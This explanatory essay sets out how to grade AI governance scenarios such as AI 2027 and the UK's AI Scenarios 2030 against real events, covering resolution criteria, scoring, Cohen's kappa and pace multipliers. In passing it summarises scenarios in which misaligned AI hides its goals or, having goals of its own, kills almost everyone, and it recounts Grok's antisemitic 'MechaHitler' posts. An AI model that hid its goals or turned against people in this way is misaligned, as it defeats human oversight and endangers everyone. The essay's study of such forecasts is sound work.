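# Checking AI governance scenarios against what happened: calibration, coverage and internal consistency

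## What a scenario simulation says, and what could count against it

A scenario describes a possible future. Governments, armies and companies use scenarios to prepare for events they cannot predict with confidence. The strategist Herman Kahn pioneered the method in the 1960s at RAND, an American research organisation. It became popular in business after the oil company Shell used it to come through the 1973 oil crisis better than its rivals, as Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues recount in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). In AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and international bodies steer AI, scenarios describe which laws pass, how quickly AI systems improve and whether states race or cooperate.

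The word "scenario" has no settled meaning. *Defining scenario* (2018) combines parts of the many competing definitions into one intended to settle the matter. A broad sense works best for comparing simulations with events, so here a scenario may be a story, a set of conditions, or one class of similar runs of a computer model. A scenario simulation is any procedure that generates scenarios step by step. The *trajectory* of a scenario or run is its dated path of events or quantities. A simulation's *ensemble* is all the scenarios or runs it produces. Some scenario makers also give each scenario a probability, called its *scenario weight*, though many decline to.

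People already plan with these simulations, and few have checked them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed AI forecasting for RAND and found that the field lacks independent validation of its influential models. It also lacks enough settled forecasts to measure *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. (If a forecaster is well calibrated, the claims that they give 70% come true about 70% of the time.)

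### Five forms of simulation

A single dated story is the easiest form to read. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025. By early 2027 its AI systems have nearly automated coding, and China steals its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. AI then speeds up AI research, and within about a year the company has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. A committee of officials and company people votes on whether to race on or slow down, and the story then splits into two endings. In the racing ending, AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down a little and its AI turns out to do what people want.

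The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five contrasting futures and was written for the British government. The office scored six uncertainties from 1 to 5 (AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation) and combined the scores into the five scenarios. They range from Slow Burn, in which progress slows and disrupts less than people expected, to Take-Off, in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and hides its goals. The office gives no likelihoods. It also leaves out anything the UK government might do, so that departments can test their own policies against each future.

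In a role-played exercise, people play governments and companies and decide what to do as events unfold, so each session has its own trajectory. In Intelligence Rising, players such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu race to develop advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their lessons from 43 games that facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, has a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people. According to its *About Us* page, play begins in the story's April 2027, just after a US company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The project has run the exercise more than 30 times, with different results: sometimes the AI follows human intentions, sometimes China invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in world war. A newer version, advertised as *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, starts in January 2028.

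A numerical model replaces the players with equations. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete on its own, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The model extends this trend to the point where AI could replace a project's whole coding staff, adjusting for changes in the supply of computing power and for AI's contribution to AI research. It then simulates progress from there to superintelligence. Nobody knows the right values for the model's parameters, so the program runs many times with different values (a Monte Carlo simulation) and produces a spread of dates. Data support only some of these values, and the modellers describe the rest as "intuitive guesses".

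Language models can also act as the players. In the experiments of *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), each agent is a language model playing an institution, such as a treasury, a central bank or a parliament, with its own objectives, powers and limits. At each step, the agent reads a description of the setting, the current state and recent events, then writes what it does next. Another component, the Game Master, runs the simulated world. It was allowed only to react, so that it could not introduce corruption by itself, and it could intervene only to stop one agent from forcing another to act without consent.

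### Whether a scenario can be wrong

Scenario makers often deny that they are predicting anything. EFRAG's *Scenario*, a glossary entry from a European body that works on company reporting, defines a scenario as a plausible description of the future based on coherent and internally consistent assumptions, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". The Government Office for Science likewise states that its five futures are not predictions. If scenarios are not predictions, later events cannot refute them, even if 2030 looks nothing like the Take-Off scenario.

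The best argument for this view comes from planning. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. The planners ask whether the scenario is plausible, whether it would matter and whether they need to prepare for it. A scenario of an invasion may therefore be useful even if the invasion never happens.

The objection holds for any one exploratory scenario, but not for the set. A department that tests a policy against five futures assumes that these futures could happen, that they differ enough to test different things, and that they cover a wide enough range for a policy that works in all five to have a decent chance in the real one. The Government Office for Science encourages these assumptions by calling its futures plausible, coherent and contrasting, but any of the assumptions can turn out false. For instance,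 the set would not cover a world in which AI progress stopped in 2026. The office notes that even the lowest score for capability means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, and in both of its slow-progress futures AI writes nearly all code by 2030.

Choosing which scenarios to include requires a judgement about the world. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI, defines a scenario as a combination of parameters, each set to a particular value. It cites work by Kilian and colleagues in which 14 parameters allow 15,116,544 combinations, of which four became scenarios. Nobody can plan for that many futures, so the makers of any usable set have to leave out almost all of them and assume that the omissions don't matter. The British team also discarded combinations that it found implausible. An ideal strategy would work in every scenario,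 but most strategies work only in some, so Convergence Analysis concedes that planners must still decide which scenarios are likelier.

Climate researchers have worked with published scenarios for decades, and they accept that later events are relevant to judging them. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* argues that researchers should regularly compare the emissions scenarios behind the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change with long-term developments. The comparison is meant to check whether the scenarios are still plausible, which is a modest standard but one that a scenario can fail.

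A set of scenarios can look plausible to every reviewer and still leave out what later happens, so plausibility at the time of writing is not enough. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* treats plausibility as the test of whether a scenario has strayed into paranoia, which is a sensible but limited check. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025) describes the opposite risk, that analysts drift away from extreme and novel possibilities because they are hard to support with evidence.

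The reply has limits, because "this could happen" is a weak claim that one run of history can almost never refute. Some scenarios don't try to predict what will happen. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a plan in story form, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", so marking it down if the two governments do something else would make no sense. But the project does claim that the plan is plausible enough to aim for, and a reader can dispute that.

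### What a reader can hold each form to

Comparing a scenario with events requires a *resolution criterion*, a rule fixed beforehand for which events make a claim true or false. The claim "China steals the model's weights" needs one because it doesn't specify which company's model counts or whose confirmation of a theft would be accepted.

It is hard to say what AI 2027 predicted. The team declares that its goal is "predictive accuracy", and it made the story concrete partly so that people could judge years later who was right. Yet it also calls the story one of many possible futures. The AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* to the story explain that its timeline is "something like our mode", meaning the single most likely course, and that the team's median dates for human-level AI were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026),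 that the team tried to write what it thought most likely on the main points, such as timing, misaligned AI and government involvement, but expected many specific details to be wrong. He recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% probability to the particular goals that the AI acquires in the story.

Any detailed story is likely to get some details wrong. If it contains twenty independent details and each has an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them do is about 1%. A list of wrong details is therefore weak evidence against AI 2027, while a wrong main point or a pace of events far from the story's would be much stronger evidence. In 2026, its authors graded the real pace at roughly 70–90% of the story's.

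Picking the most likely event at every step does not make a scenario realistic. Lifland gives the example of a startling event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the more likely option will never include one, but the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, if the months are independent. A realistic story therefore has to contain some individually improbable events, and Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably has too few. AI 2027 also has two endings, neither with a precise probability. Its authors thought the racing ending more likely, and added the other to show what success might look like and to avoid seeming more confident than they were.

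The British scenarios have no probabilities attached, so their calibration can't be measured. A reader can still check their *coverage*, which is whether what happens lies within the range of the scenarios. A miss is hard to establish because the office expects the real future to mix elements of all five scenarios and perhaps to move from one to another. The scenarios also leave out British policy, so if Parliament passes a law that keeps people in work, low displacement in 2030 would be poor evidence against a scenario that assumed no such law. Outside the scenarios, the office makes some ordinary forecasts that events can test. For example, it expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated towards 2030, even though many companies and countries compete at the frontier in one of its scenarios.

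Counting the endings of a role-played exercise does not give their real-world probabilities, because the organisers choose the opening position and the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events across their games. This is evidence about what players do in the race the game sets up, and the researchers present the game as a way to explore plausible futures. The fairer test is *behavioural consistency*, meaning whether simulated actors act in line with their stated aims and constraints, and with the known conduct of those they represent. In the games, for example, technology firms stressed safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally, and one can check whether real firms do the same.

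Numerical models are the most testable, because they give probabilities for dated events. In December 2025 Lifland's forecast for the full automation of coding gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The middle 80% of this forecast spans more than 57 years, so it is hard to fault and not much help to a planner. *Sharpness*, which is how narrow a forecast is regardless of its accuracy, therefore matters as well as coverage. The model also needs a *baseline*, a simple rival forecast that it has to beat, such as METR's trend extended at a constant rate of growth with no further adjustments. A quicker test is a *hindcast*, which starts the model in the past and compares its output with what happened next.

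The model's forecast and Lifland's own forecast have to be checked separately. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the full automation of coding. Lifland moved this to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. If coding is fully automated in 2030, the model's forecast will have been closer than Lifland's. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not been clear about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some of its forecasters had assumed no slowdown. Its forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. If a government imposed a long pause, that assumption would no longer hold, so a late arrival would not count against the dates.

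Language-model agents write fluent, reasonable-sounding decisions. This is a problem because researchers usually judge such simulations by how plausible they look and rarely by what happened, as Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) observe in *GPS-Bench*. Behavioural consistency is a natural test here too, but only where an agent represents a particular person or institution. The governments in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* are stylised communist, socialist and federal systems, so how a real treasury behaves hardly counts against them. Hindcasts with language models also risk *leakage*, in which information about the outcome reaches a model that is supposed to predict it. For example, a model may have learned from its training data how the real episode ended.

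Readers can find some faults in a scenario before any outcomes are known. *Coherence* means that a set of probabilities together follows the rules of probability. A forecaster who gives a law a 30% chance of passing by June and a 20% chance of passing by December of the same year has made an error, whatever the legislature does. *Causal consistency* means that the causes a scenario assumes support each event in it, or at least don't contradict it. If a chip shortage stops all progress in one chapter, a leap in capability in the next needs an explanation.

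### An invented example

Suppose a simulator released in January 2025 covers the period to the end of 2026. Its ensemble has three weighted scenarios: Licensing (0.2), Patchwork (0.5) and Hands-off (0.3). For each scenario, the simulator also gives the probability of a "yes" to each of three questions. The last column shows the invented outcomes.

| Question | Licensing (0.2) | Patchwork (0.5) | Hands-off (0.3) | Outcome |
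|---|---|---|---|---|
| A national law requires approval before release | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | No |
| Five or more states have frontier-AI safety laws | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes |
| A leading developer publicly pauses training | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Yes |

The weights add up to 1, so the simulator assigns no probability to a fourth scenario. The probabilities in a row or column don't have to add up to 1, because each belongs to a separate yes-or-no question and several of the events can happen together. No scenario makes an answer certain. Under Licensing, for example, the simulator still gives a 10% chance that no national approval law exists by the end of 2026.

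## Turning a scenario into claims that events can settle

The simulator in the invented example came with three yes-or-no questions, but someone has to turn a prose story like AI 2027 into a list of claims before anyone can grade it. The choices that person makes can affect the score as much as the events do.

### From a sentence to a claim

In one sentence of AI 2027, the US Defense Department quietly but significantly expands its direct contracts with OpenBrain, the story's leading company, for cyber operations, data analysis and research, while bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the integration.

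A grader first has to decide what counts as a prediction. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027. Its grader counted anything that could reasonably pass for a prediction, even "the hype is building". The grader also gave part of the essay to o3-mini, a language model from early 2025. The model listed 29 predictions, of which the grader accepted 23, and it found two that the grader had missed. Two careful human readers would probably produce different lists too.

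A correct prediction deserves little credit if it was easy to make. In AI 2027, OpenBrain trains its model to follow a written specification of good behaviour. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review of its own scenario, acknowledges that companies already did this when the story came out and calls the prediction easy. A list full of easy predictions would make any scenario look good. The grader of the 2021 essay therefore scored each prediction for correctness and also for difficulty, from 1 for something generally known to 5 for a prescient claim with no existing trend to support it.

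The next step is to split each sentence into separate claims. The sentence about contracts contains at least five: the department's contracts with the leading company grow, they cover those three kinds of work, the growth attracts little attention, integration is slow, and bureaucracy is the reason. A grader who treats these as one claim can end up marking all of them right or wrong because of a single part. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland add a particular type of contract and a high-priority rating, but say they are not at all confident in this choice and made it to be concrete. It would therefore be unfair to count that detail as a full prediction.

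Graders can disagree about when a scenario says an event will happen. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) places the sentence in the story's early 2026. But the sentence's footnote comes after the notes on China's push in mid-2026 and before those on the AI systems of early 2027, which points to late 2026. An event in March 2026 would be on time by FutureSearch's dating but more than half a year early by the order of the footnotes.

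The resolution criterion must then specify how much growth counts as "significant", which sources can confirm it, and which real company stands in for OpenBrain. Choosing the company is the hardest part. *AI 2027* places OpenBrain's rivals 3–9 months behind, but in early 2026 its team estimated that the lead among the top American companies was 0–2 months. A reader objected that the team never said which company had that lead, and asked how they could grade themselves without naming it. The same reader also objected to the team's statement that companies "frequently" update their models, having taken it to mean retraining every day or week.

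A precise criterion can also be a poor measure of what was predicted. The AI Futures Project used one particular survey to grade a prediction about how much AI is on the public's mind. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the team called this its biggest predictive error and wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure, because AI seems much more salient than a year earlier even though the survey shows no progress. The team may well be right, but it was also right to report the miss, since replacing every measure that gives a bad result would make the predictions look more accurate than they were.

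### Counting the verdicts

An independent tracker, run from Hamburg by someone with no ties to the authors, follows 53 predictions from AI 2027. AI agents gather the evidence, and a person approves each change of verdict. In April 2026 the tracker listed 14 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. These counts support very different headlines:

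| What counts as a success | Out of which predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | All 53 | 14 of 53 (26%) |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | All 53 | 27 of 53 (51%) |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | The 44 that are testable | 27 of 44 (61%) |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | The 31 with a definite verdict | 27 of 31 (87%) |

The tracker's maker reports the 51% figure. As a success rate, it is too harsh because it counts the 22 emerging and untestable predictions as failures. The 87% figure excludes them, which would be fair only if they were as likely to come true as the rest, and nobody knows whether they are. Scores also depend on how partial hits are counted. The State of AI Report, which grades its own yearly forecasts, scores 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits get half credit.

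The labels are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Labelling a prediction "on track" is itself a forecast, because the event has not happened yet. None of the six labels means "wrong", so a failed prediction can only be labelled "behind", and it could keep that label for years.

The list of predictions being graded can also change between gradings. For its August regrade, the AI Futures Project dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions and late-2025 computing predictions. Its estimate of the real pace of events rose from about 65% of the scenario's pace in February to 70–90% in August, but the two estimates are based on different lists.

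According to the tracker's maker, most capability predictions are running late, while several about safety, security and governance have come early. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) gives nearly the opposite picture, with the technical forecasts roughly on track and a large political one wrong. In AI 2027, China centralises its AI companies and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete, and the AI Futures Project agrees that this part of its story has not happened. The tracker's examples of early governance predictions include the relationship between the Defense Department and the AI companies, but that verdict depends heavily on the criterion used.

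### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. In February 2026 the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label officials normally reserve for companies connected to foreign adversaries, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. FutureSearch dates the designation to February, but the formal determination came on 3 March, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

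FutureSearch compares two passages of AI 2027 with these events. One is the sentence about Pentagon contracts. In the other, set in May 2027, OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, politically suspect staff and "AI safety sympathizers", the last group because they might become whistleblowers. FutureSearch acknowledges that in the story a lab pushes out individuals, whereas the government blacklisted a whole company, but it finds the same political logic in both: officials present a commitment to safety as disloyalty.

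How good are these matches? The table grades each of them under three possible criteria, as of early December 2026.

| Criterion | Pentagon contracts (late 2026) | Safety sympathisers sidelined (May 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | The department expands its direct contracts with the leading developer in the second half of 2026. **Not met by these events** | The leading developer sidelines or fires its own staff over their safety sympathies by the end of May 2027. **Still open** |
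| Middling | The department expands a direct contract with any top American developer by the end of 2026. **Met, by OpenAI** | The government or a leading developer shuts people or a company out of AI work because of their views on AI safety. **Disputed** |
| Generous | The department has a direct contract with a top American developer. **Met, in July 2025** | The government punishes a developer in a dispute over safety limits. **Met, over a year early** |

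OpenAI appears in the table because it expanded its Pentagon contract and accepted the terms Anthropic had refused. FutureSearch says OpenAI resembles the story's company more closely, since OpenBrain's relations with the government start out cosy. This weakens the comparison, because a grader who may pick the company after the fact can use OpenAI to confirm a prediction of close cooperation or Anthropic to confirm a prediction of conflict, and will find something confirmed by almost any mix of events.

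The middling criterion for the sidelining claim depends on the government's motive, and American judges disagree about it. Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that both rulings can stand because the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person". Unlike the California judge, the Washington majority concluded that the order came from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had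 no connection to its public advocacy on AI safety.

A grader who had written "because of their views on AI safety" would therefore have marked the claim as met in August and had reason to doubt it in September. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation that the Washington court upheld stays in force, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026).

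A third match shows why it helps to split a prediction into separate claims. In AI 2027, the government threatens to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to consolidate AI resources. In reality, the Pentagon threatened to use the same law to make Anthropic remove its safety limits. The claim that the government would make the threat is therefore true, but the claim about its purpose is false.

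The comparison also leaves out a passage that can be checked against events. In another footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that neither Congress nor the courts step in because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. The California judge had already blocked a designation by April 2026, which counts against this explanation. The Washington majority's ruling fits it better. According to Steptoe's lawyers, the court held that judges should resolve ambiguity in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

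This makes the case decent evidence that AI 2027 picked the right subject, conflict between the government and people who care about AI safety, but much weaker evidence that it correctly predicted how the conflict would go.

### The incident that turns on a footnote

One doubtful case is the scenario's prediction that by late 2025, AI systems in real use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler".

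The sentence looks false on its own, but a footnote explains that the earlier incidents were interesting because users did not seem to have prompted or encouraged them. It adds that people will still be able to get AI systems to say all sorts of things if they try. The AI Futures Project calls the episode a potential counterexample but does not decide whether it is one, because the episode mixed user prompting with the chatbot's own behaviour.

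The footnote is a legitimate defence because it was published with the story, before the incident, but it doesn't cover mixed cases. With a rule that an incident counts if the chatbot gives such replies to users who did not ask for them, graders could have settled the matter by reading the posts. Without one, the fair course is to report the total twice, once with the claim as a miss and once without it.

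### Two older forecasts

Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like* appeared in August 2021, before ChatGPT, and describes each year from 2022 to 2026. The 2025 evaluation covers the first three:

| Year described | Totally correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Totally incorrect | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 |

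The evaluation's bottom row has 8 and 6 in the middle columns, which doesn't match its yearly figures. The share of fully correct predictions falls from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected when a story looks further ahead. Getting 19 of 35 right is impressive for an essay that its author never meant as a list of predictions. The grading took only about an hour, though, and relied mostly on intuition. The grader changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027.

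Kokotajlo reviewed the essay in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen chatbots, models that reason in writing before they answer, and American restrictions on chip exports to China, although he put the restrictions in 2024 and they came in 2022. His clearest misses were the social predictions of a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate systems for different ideological groups.

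The interview shows that vague claims are hard to settle, even for the person who wrote them. Kokotajlo thinks he overestimated how fast companies would build new chip factories, but finds his predictions too imprecise to judge by how much. He first concedes that he was wrong about propaganda, then adds that its effect could be negligible, or exactly as large as he predicted without anyone noticing. He would have counted his prediction of a divided internet as correct if the split between X and its rival Bluesky had gone further. Collier objects that the essay attributed the division to AI. If the grader had scored the event and its cause as separate claims, a divided internet would have earned credit only for the event.

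Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted human-level AI by 2027, has a more careful scorecard. *Situational Awareness* (2026), which shares the essay's title, rates three of the essay's predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and states in advance what evidence would change each verdict. The "wrong" verdict concerns Aschenbrenner's expectation that freely downloadable models would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead through secrecy. By mid-2026, freely downloadable Chinese models were about 3–6 months behind the best closed ones. The verdict goes back to "open" if the gap exceeds about 18 months for two model generations in a row.

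This rule keeps later changes of mind from affecting the scorecard, but the grader must still choose how to read the original claim. On a narrow reading, Aschenbrenner claimed only that the very best models would stay secret, which is still true. The grader chose the broader reading because the essay's policy advice depends on it. This verdict seems to have drawn the most disagreement in the discussion under *How did Leo do?*, an earlier evaluation of the same essay.

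### Where graders go wrong

Hindsight makes a loose match between a scenario and an event look closer than it is. Nobody reading about sidelined "sympathizers" in April 2025 would have concluded that the Pentagon was going to blacklist a company, but after the event the two look strikingly similar. One test is whether a reader who had only the story could have written down the criterion that the event now satisfies.

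People who look for resemblances also tend to find them. FutureSearch acknowledges that it cannot measure how many of the story's details were right, and it mentions one large absence, China. But passages chosen because they resemble the news cannot give a success rate. FutureSearch also contributed to the original AI 2027 timelines forecast, where its dates were the most conservative, so it isn't a complete outsider.

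Authors who grade their own predictions know what they meant, which helps them interpret footnotes but can bias the rest of their grading. The AI Futures Project predicted that coding agents would take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. It did not find an especially large amount of such use, but still judged the "spirit" of the prediction correct. An outsider might have marked that detail wrong. Self-graders can also be too hard on themselves. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecaster's prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal during the year. After a flurry of AI proofs, she decided that the prediction had failed, but then found the matter more ambiguous than she had assumed.

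Graders also prefer claims that are easy to grade. The creator of Manifold's prediction market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* avoids questions that nobody could resolve accurately. This is sensible for a market, but it skews the sample towards claims about revenue and benchmarks. AI 2027's most important claims are about whether AI systems really share their makers' goals, and a reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong. A high score on the gradable claims is therefore only indirect evidence for the second half of the story.

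### Fairer grading

Most of these problems have known remedies. The easiest is to set the list of claims, the dates, the criteria and the accepted sources before the events happen, ideally on the day the scenario comes out. AI 2027 is already out, but its claims about 2027 are still open, so graders could write criteria for them now.

Several people should then grade the same list without seeing one another's verdicts, and they will disagree. For example, *Checking in on AI-2027* finds the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated", while the AI Futures Project found surprisingly slow progress on a leading coding benchmark that one of those predictions covered.

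Raw agreement exaggerates how reliable the verdicts are, because two graders who both say "met" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of claims on which the graders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two graders judge 50 claims. Both mark 30 as met and 8 as not met. Of the other 12, the first grader alone marks 7 as met and the second alone marks 5. They agree on 38 of 50, or 76%. The first grader says "met" 74% of the time and the second 70%, so they would agree by chance on 0.74 × 0.70 + 0.26 × 0.30 = 59.6% of the claims. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596), or about 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With a kappa that low, the graders should rewrite the criteria before anyone quotes the score.

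The remaining remedy is to grade a rival scenario from the same date by the same rules. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether 14 confirmed predictions out of 53 is a good result. For numerical claims, surveys of forecasters can provide the comparison. AI 2027 predicted that AI would score 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best result was 74.5%. Forecasters in one survey predicted 88% by the end of the year, and the result was 81%. Both predictions were too high, so the miss is weak evidence of a flaw particular to AI 2027.

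Testing a scenario's governance claims requires a rival scenario to compare them with. Few people have written one as detailed as AI 2027, although Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to offer thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. Events can favour one scenario over the other only where the two disagree. If the Pentagon bought more AI in both, its contracts would favour neither. A rival in which China's AI companies stayed independent through 2026 would have been more accurate than AI 2027 on that point.

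## Measuring whether events run ahead of or behind a scenario

Getting a date wrong is a different mistake from predicting the wrong event. Scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose in 2025 as AI 2027 predicted, but more slowly, so the error was in timing. AI 2027 also predicted that China would centralise its AI development, which is harder to classify. If Chinese companies keep competing for years, a later date would not make the prediction correct, and the error would be in direction.

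Moving a scenario's dates can correct an error in timing, but if the predicted event is never going to happen, it only delays the discovery that the scenario was wrong. Until the outcome is clear, the best test is whether the steps that would lead to the event have begun. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described China's awakening to AI as not having happened yet, which treats the prediction as late. The project expected that China, like the rest of the world, had become somewhat more alert to advanced AI. But this fits equally well with a future in which Chinese companies stay independent, so it gives little reason to consider the prediction late rather than wrong.

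### The pace multiplier

In its February 2026 grading of AI 2027, the AI Futures Project used a "pace of progress" multiplier to measure how fast events were moving where they seemed to follow the scenario. A value of 1 means that events are keeping pace with the scenario, 2 means that they are moving twice as fast, and 0.5 means half as fast. For an event with a date, the multiplier is the time from the scenario's publication to the predicted date, divided by the time from publication to when the event actually happened.

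OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and $500 billion in October. AI 2027 has valuations of $500 billion in June, so a rise that takes two months in the scenario took six in reality, and the multiplier is 2/6, or about 0.33. Because these intervals are short, the multiplier could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.49, depending on which days in June and October are used. Lifland has put the project's own figure for valuation at 44%.

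Early data rarely show whether a scenario is off by a fixed delay or by a constant multiplier on its pace, but the two give different forecasts. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found progress roughly one month behind, because the predictions for August had come true by the end of September. If a one-off hold-up caused the lag, it should stay at one month, and the events the scenario places in January 2027 would happen in February. But if five months of the scenario take six months in reality, the multiplier is about 0.83 and the lag keeps growing. The scenario reaches January 2027 21 months after its publication, so those events would take about 25 months (21/0.83) and happen in May.

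### The gradings of February and August 2026

The project's February figure, roughly 65% of the predicted pace, combines several quantitative measures.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Behind |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 | Behind |
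| Speed-up of AI software research from using AI | Rising through 2025 | By December, about the level the authors had assumed for early 2025 | Behind |
| Computing power | Steady growth | Mostly as predicted, except perhaps the largest training run | Mostly on pace |
| 80% coding time horizon | Two different curves | One set of measurements | 1.04 or 0.66 |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The project first averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58–66% depending on whether it used means or medians. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project prefers the lower figures because 7 of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which would otherwise dominate the result. The project is more interested in what AI can do with computing power than in how much of it companies have, and it can track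 capabilities directly.

That is a sensible reason, but AI 2027 came out without categories or weights, so the graders chose them when they already knew much of what had happened. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it set in 2027, when AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They would start in about April 2028 at 58% and in about May 2027 at 84%, so the averaging method alone moves the start by nearly a year. The project also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so it moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

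The August regrade in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70–90%. The graders left out the largest Chinese company's computing budget because they lacked data, and they graded the research speed-up from public AI models separately from the speed-up from internal ones. Kokotajlo used about 75% for his own forecast, which would put the automation of coding in mid-2027. At 60%, it would come in early 2028.

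In the discussion of that update, one of the authors conceded that the project perhaps should have left out public awareness of AI, its worst miss, because public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI advances. Without that category, the estimated dates would have been earlier. Leaving it out is right for forecasting when AI will reach some level, but a grade of AI 2027 as a description of the world should include it, so the two purposes need separate numbers.

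### Choosing the curve and the starting point

An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of coding task it completes 80% of the time, where length is how long a person needs to do the task. METR's measurements of this horizon were moving at 1.04 times the pace of one AI 2027 curve and 0.66 times the pace of another.

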